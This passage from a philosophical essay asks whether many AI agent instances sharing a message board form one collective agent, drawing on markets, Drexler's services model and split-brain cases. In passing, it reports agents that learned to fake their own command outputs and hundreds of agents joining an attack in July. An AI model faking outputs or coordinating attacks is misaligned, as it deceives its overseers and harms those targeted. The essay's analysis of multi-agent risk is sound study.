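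Similar dispositions explain much more. Other agents had opened a separate board five hours before PHASEONE10841 opened the main one. Two agents seem to have invented personal mailboxes independently. At least three had learned to fake the output of their own commands before a fourth published the method that spread. OpenAI dates unexpected communication between its agents to May, two months before this group existed, and one researcher told Wijk and colleagues that the agents' training had included some collaboration with other agents. But similar dispositions do not explain the particular commitments on the board. Somebody who knew only KAM1196A's task and character could not have predicted when it would give up its run.

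Grinbaum himself comes closer to describing a collective agent. He distinguishes the message board, which only stores text, from "the Board", an entity that the agents' messages created. He says nobody designed the Board, it outlasted its members, it was one thing with different roles inside it, and its members treated its demands as reasons to act. He calls this *self-transcendence*, meaning that the agents created an order among themselves that then constrained them as if it came from outside.

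Grinbaum regards the Board as an effective organisation but doesn't claim that it meets every criterion of corporate agency. Its membership kept changing, its boundaries were porous and it had no unified way of making decisions. He compares it with queues and markets, which also constrain the people in them. His argument therefore implies little about goals, since a queue can make people wait without having any. He also warns against the press's talk of a "swarm" or a "hive mind". A story with a single protagonist is easier to follow, but it can draw attention away from the people who designed and supervised the agents.

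Controlled experiments could separate the three readings better than the transcripts can:

| Experiment | Leaders and followers | Similar agents with a channel | One collective agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop only the coordinators | Work stalls | Agents carry on, with more duplicated work | Others take over the roles and the unfinished projects |
| Run the same agents without a board | Few try to attack | Many try separately | Few try to attack |
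| Offer key agents a certain pass if they leave now | They stay if their leaders tell them to | They leave | They hand over their work first |
| Forge a coordinator's order that would damage a shared project | Agents obey | Each agent considers its own task | Agents veto the order |

The existing evidence about the board as a whole best fits similar agents sharing a channel. The team that restored the missing file is a stronger candidate for a collective agent. Its members had a common project, a rule about who could act and a way to replace an absent colleague, and D's decision to wait for a veto is hard to explain without these arrangements. If several instances did act as one agent that week, that agent may have included only a handful working on one project, and not the hundreds of others using the same board.

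## Objections to treating a distributed system as one agent

Some philosophers would deny that even the team that restored the missing file was an agent. On their view, B looked after the file, D put it back, and no further participant called "the team" did anything.

### Whatever a group does, its members do

Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. Everything a group does consists of things its members do.
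2. Each member acts on its own beliefs and goals.
3. Those beliefs and goals therefore explain everything the group does.
4. So a statement about the group's goal is shorthand for statements about its members.

A company that outlasts everyone in it is a hard case for this argument. If the whole staff changes over forty years and the company still aims to sell cars, the goal seems to belong to nobody in particular. Kirk Ludwig answers this in *Do corporations have minds of their own?* (2017). A banknote can buy things only because people accept that it can, and philosophers call this kind of function a *status function*. Ludwig describes a job in a company as a *status role*, a status function that a person performs partly by deliberately acting in that role, as a treasurer does when signing a cheque. The roles last while different people fill them, so we can explain the company's persistence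 without giving it a mind. B's position was similar, since B "owned" the file only because the other agents accepted it as the owner.

Manuel Velasquez argues that actions always originate in a corporation's members. According to Fourie, however, Velasquez admits that the corporation also shapes what its members intend, which makes the third step less secure. D waited for a veto because the team had a rule about who could write the file, so anyone who explains the wait by D's intentions soon has to refer to the group's arrangements.

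List and Pettit give a different reply, which is that a group can hold a view that few or none of its members hold. The website agents' votes on the premises, for example, commit them to a move they all oppose. List and Pettit infer that facts about group agents are not readily reducible to facts about individuals, and that nobody could predict the former from the latter. Kurt Sylvan argues in *How to Be a Redundant Realist* (2012) that this inference is invalid. It fails for the website agents, since anyone with their ballots and the voting rule can work out the group's view. So one can accept that group agents are real while holding that facts about them add nothing to a complete account of their members.

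I think Sylvan is right about the inference, but a redundant fact can still be useful. Suppose twenty agents share a file, each is willing to restore it, and each is busy 80% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that all twenty are busy at the same time is 0.8²⁰, or about 1%. Someone who knows only that the group keeps the file available can predict with about 99% confidence that it will be restored immediately. Predicting *which* agent will restore it would require tracking all twenty. A reductionist can explain why this shortcut works and still have good reason to use it.

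Treating a system as one agent is a useless shortcut when we can predict just as much from its members' own goals with no more effort, as with a hundred agents that each answer one customer's e-mails. Reductionists are also right that changing a group's goal requires changing its members, the messages between them or the rules that connect them.

Part of the appeal of reductionism is moral. Shortly after the Second World War, H. D. Lewis argued that respect for individuals requires accepting that only individuals act and are responsible for what they do. But predicting a company's behaviour as if it were one agent doesn't stop anyone from holding its directors responsible.

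### If prediction is enough, markets are agents

If we ascribe a goal to a group whenever doing so helps us predict it, we may count far too many things as agents. For example, suppose that in a market for computing time, at a price of £p an hour, buyers want 100 − 10p hours and sellers offer 10p. Supply and demand match at £5, with 50 hours sold. If the price rises to £6, sellers offer 60 hours but buyers want only 40, and the unsold hours push the price back down. The market therefore looks as if it has the goal of balancing supply and demand.

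A single agent that wanted to maximise buyers' total benefit minus sellers' costs would also choose 50 hours, because the fiftieth hour is worth £5 to a buyer and costs £5 to supply. If electricity adds £2 to the cost of every hour, the market sells 40 hours at £6, and the single agent would choose 40 too.

Requiring an agent to be non-trivial excludes a device that follows the same rule whatever happens around it, but it doesn't exclude the market, whose output changes with the sellers' costs. Jørgensen and colleagues may not object to including the market, since they mention markets, and even flowers and the insects that pollinate them, as examples of groups that can work as a team without sharing objectives.

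Comparing rival explanations is a better test of whether the market has a goal. Suppose one company buys out all the sellers and restricts supply to increase its profit. It will sell about 33 hours at £6.67, whereas an agent that wanted the greatest total benefit would still choose 50. If we assume instead that buyers and sellers each look after their own interests, we can predict all three results correctly from just the two sides' costs and benefits. Assuming that the market also has a goal is unnecessary and makes the predictions worse.

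A city does badly in the same comparison. Say 4,000 drivers cross it each morning by two routes, each with a wide road that always takes 45 minutes and a narrow road that takes one minute for every 100 cars on it. The drivers split evenly, so each journey takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes. The city then opens a very short link that lets drivers use both narrow roads and avoid the wide ones. Everybody takes it, and the journey now lasts 40 + 40 = 80 minutes. No driver can do better alone, because switching to a wide road would make the journey 85 minutes. An agent that wanted the shortest average journey would send only 500 drivers over the link, which would bring the average to just under 65 minutes. Mathematicians can construct a quantity that the drivers do jointly minimise, but it isn't travel time, and they have to derive it from the drivers' individual choices.

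One could also require more than prediction before calling a system an agent. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* requires an agent to direct its actions at an objective, represent how actions lead to outcomes, and adapt when that relationship changes. This test would exclude most markets, because traders know their own costs and needs, but usually nothing in the market represents what the total benefit would be if 30 hours were sold instead of 50. However, applying the test requires looking inside the system.

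Levin suggests finding the most efficient way to change what a system does. A clock needs rewiring, a thermostat needs a new set point, an animal responds to rewards, and a person may need only a good argument. Treating a system as more persuadable than it is, for example by ascribing hopes to a thermostat, doesn't help anyone predict or control it. One letter to a company's directors may change what thousands of employees do, but changing a market's output requires changing the traders' costs, wants or trading rules. A swarm that changes course when its coordinator gets new information is more like the company than the market.

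The objection defeats the view that a group is an agent whenever attributing a goal to it successfully predicts its behavior, but not the stricter view that the attribution must also predict better, or with less effort, than the alternatives.

### No single point of view

A market also has nobody who weighs the buyers' interests against the sellers' and decides for the whole. The philosophers Christine Korsgaard and Carol Rovane both connect being one agent with this kind of weighing. Someone who wants to finish a report tonight and also sleep can't do both, so they have to weigh the two wants together and choose one. If each member of a swarm settles only its own conflicts, the swarm has no point of view from which to settle anything. On this argument, we should count many agents.

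A swarm might meet Korsgaard's and Rovane's standards for agency, because neither philosopher requires a single brain. Korsgaard argues in *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency* (1989) that a person has to be unified because they have only one body to act with, so parts that disagree must reach some agreement before they can act. Rovane, in *The Bounds of Agency* (1998), requires a commitment to resolve contradictions and to decide in light of everything one believes and values. She accepts that several human beings can share such a commitment, and that one human being can contain more than one agent.

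Instances that share a memory can still work against each other, which makes it harder to treat them as one agent. Suppose two instances look after a charity's website and keep a common file of notes. With £20 left for the month, one keeps renting a spare server to protect the site, and the other keeps cancelling it to save money. Both have read the same notes, including each other's reasons. Each rental costs £2 even if it is cancelled within the hour, so after ten rentals the £20 is gone and the site has no spare server.

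A coordinating program could end the conflict between the two instances without weighing their proposals. A script could always accept the cheaper one, but it would then cancel the spare server even when the main one had failed. If the coordinator is a third instance that reads both proposals and chooses between them, it does deliberate, but perhaps it is the agent and the other two are its tools. The case for counting all three as one agent is stronger if the other two can object and their objections sometimes change the decision. The deliberation then takes place in the messages between them, much as a person may work out a decision on paper.

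This objection applies to markets and to most of the group behind the July attack, since those agents had separate tasks and no agreed way to settle disagreements. It doesn't apply to a small team that argues a question out and then acts on the answer. A tester can look for which kind of system a swarm is by creating a conflict, for example by halving its budget, and watching whether its parts keep undoing each other's work.

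### Copies that act alike

Parts of a system that never interfere with each other may still not be acting together. Two thermostats from the same factory can both switch on at 20 °C without cooperating. Similarly, copies of a model share their weights, so similar inputs tend to produce similar actions. The shared weights are enough to explain this similarity, so it isn't evidence that the copies form one agent.

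Copies of a model can be very similar without acting as one agent, as when they are given opposed tasks. Ann asks one instance to sell her van for as much as possible, but no less than £6,000. Bob asks another instance of the same model to buy it for as little as possible, but no more than £8,000. Any price between those limits gives Ann and Bob a combined gain of £2,000. Suppose the wording of the advertisement makes the model stubborn half the time, and always affects both copies alike. The sale falls through when both are stubborn, and they agree on £7,000 when neither is.

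The copies now match perfectly. If we learn whether one is stubborn, we know whether the other is, which is 1 bit of shared information. But half the sales fail, so the average gain is £1,000 instead of a possible £2,000. A single agent controlling both sides would never lose a sale and would have no reason to haggle.

Copies that know they are copies are harder to classify. Suppose two copies must each choose to be flexible or stubborn. If both are flexible, each gains £1,000. If both are stubborn, neither gains anything. If only one is stubborn, it gains £1,500 and the other gains £500. A copy that assumes the other will be flexible regardless will be stubborn. A copy that expects the other to make the same choice it does will be flexible, because £1,000 is better than nothing. Two copies that both reason in this second way will coordinate without communicating. I would still count them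 as two agents, because each would take more money from the other if it could.

The objection therefore succeeds against any argument from similarity alone, including one based on how suddenly hundreds of agents joined the July attack. But it doesn't show that copies can't be one agent. If Ann's and Bob's instances told each other their secret limits and closed the sale at once, that would be hard to explain from their instructions, since an instance that reveals its limit weakens its own side, and it would be some evidence of a goal that the instances share and their users don't. It would also be a mistake to infer separate agents from different behavior alone, since one surgeon's two hands do quite different things during an operation.

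### Services without a goal at the top

Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) argues that even a system that can do almost anything may have no goal of its own. He describes advanced AI as a collection of services, such as translation, each of which delivers a limited result with limited time and resources. One service can develop new services, so the collection could grow to cover nearly every task people want done without anyone building a single general agent. If the services compete and work for different customers, the collection needn't have a utility function even if every service in it does.

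For example, a town that wants a bridge might use one service to survey the river, another to draft twenty designs, and others to test and price the designs. The council then picks a design. Each service finishes within the hour, and its goal boundary ends at its own output, so its success doesn't depend on whether the bridge is built.

*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, a 2025 paper from IBM Research, gives a reason to doubt that a system made of limited parts must lack goals. It argues that a language model by itself captures only correlations between prompts and responses, but that interacting models, tools and people can form a system that reasons about causes and has "a type of (collective) agency". Suppose the town connects its services in a loop, so that any design failing the load test goes back to the drafting service with the reason it failed. The loop will keep producing new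 designs until one passes, whatever the river or the price of steel. The actor-critic program is a proven case of this, since its two parts together maximise a reward that neither has as its goal.

Competition might have a similar effect without anybody planning it. Suppose engineering firms each month drop the drafting service that won them the fewest contracts. Even if no service aims at winning contracts, after a few years the surviving ones will tend to produce designs that councils like to buy, which may not make the best bridges. I don't think this makes the drafting market an agent, any more than the market in computing time is one, because the selection of each service separately explains the result. But it does show that a system can drift toward an outcome that no service in it pursues.

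Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, list very large collectives of AI agents as one of four routes from human-level AI to superintelligence, by which they mean a system more capable than large organisations of people. They estimate that each year hardware improves by a factor of about 1.5, spending on it grows by a factor of 2.5, and algorithms become 3 times as efficient. Together these multiply to roughly a factor of 10 a year. If that continued for a decade, anyone who can run one instance today could run more instances than there are people. Genewein and colleagues stress that the trend may not last.

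This argument is that collectives could become extremely capable. Drexler would agree, but it doesn't settle whether they would have goals of their own. I think he is right that a collective can be capable without having a unified goal. It would still be a mistake to treat a set of services as safe because nobody gave the whole set a goal. Jørgensen and colleagues cite his report when they warn that simple AI systems might form a "super-agent" by accident. They also cite work on harms that can happen without a super-agent, in which AI agents that each act rationally use up a resource they all depend on.

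### Brains are made of parts too

Some of these objections would also count against treating a human being as one agent. Levin points out that every known mind belongs to a system made of parts. Marvin Minsky's *The Society of Mind* (1986) describes a child building a tower of blocks through many small processes. One finds a block, another grasps it and another puts it in place, but none of them could do anything we would call thinking. If a system made of such parts can't have goals, we would have to deny that the child wants to build a tower.

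If a group's goal explained nothing because its members do everything the group does, a person's goal would explain nothing either, since the person's cells do everything the person does. Ludwig could answer that employees have intentions and brain cells don't, so the employees' goals might explain what happens better than the company's goal does, while a person's goal has no such alternative. That is a real difference, although Levin would say that cells have small goals of their own. It gives the reductionist a good reason to compare the two explanations case by case, but it doesn't prove that the members' goals are always the better explanation.

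The demand for a single point of view is hard to apply to patients whose surgeons cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain to treat epilepsy. Thomas Nagel discusses one in *Brain Bisection and the Unity of Consciousness* (1971). The patient held a pipe out of sight in his left hand, which the right half of the brain mainly controls, and then had to write what it was with that hand. The hand slowly wrote "PI". Then it sped up, changed the I to an E, and finished the word as "PENCIL", apparently because the left half of the brain had guessed from the first letters and taken over. The hand then crossed out the ending and drew a pipe.

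This resembles the two instances that kept renting and cancelling a server. Yet in everyday life split-brain patients mostly act like anyone else, and Nagel concluded that no whole number of minds fits them. A reasonable requirement for being one agent is to *usually* settle conflicts before they spoil what the agent is doing. Most people meet this requirement, and so do some teams. Requiring an agent to settle every conflict would be too strict, because it would rule out both these patients during the experiment and someone who sets an alarm every night and then switches it off every morning to go back to sleep.

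Korsgaard's point about the body holds up better in this comparison. The two halves of a patient's brain share one pair of legs and can't walk to two places at once, so they are under constant pressure to agree. Two AI instances can act separately. A shared budget or a single signing key puts some of the same pressure on them, because they can't spend the same money twice, but many swarms have neither.

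Other objections distinguish a person from a swarm by a property that most AI systems may lack. Velasquez held that beliefs and purposes literally exist in a person's conscious mind, and that we can ascribe them to a group only "as if" it had them. Enactivists tie agency to the way living things maintain themselves. As Fourie explains, they require a system to create its own boundary instead of having an observer draw it, to have standards that come from the conditions of its own existence, and to regulate how it interacts with its surroundings. Barandiaran and Almendros apply these conditions and conclude that current language models are not agents.

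But these standards count against a single instance as much as against a swarm. Someone who accepts them should say that the story of the slow home network contains no Claude agents, rather than one or eighteen. They would still need another word for whatever went looking for the neighbours' access points.

The comparison with brains bears on Drexler's argument, but not on the objections about markets and similar copies, which don't depend on the system being made of parts. The brain proves that simple parts can make up a system with goals. However, evolution selected animals largely as wholes, since an animal's heart and brain normally survive or die together. Services can win customers at one another's expense, so a collection of them gets no comparable push toward a common goal. Developers supply that push when they train a swarm by rewarding every member for the joint result.
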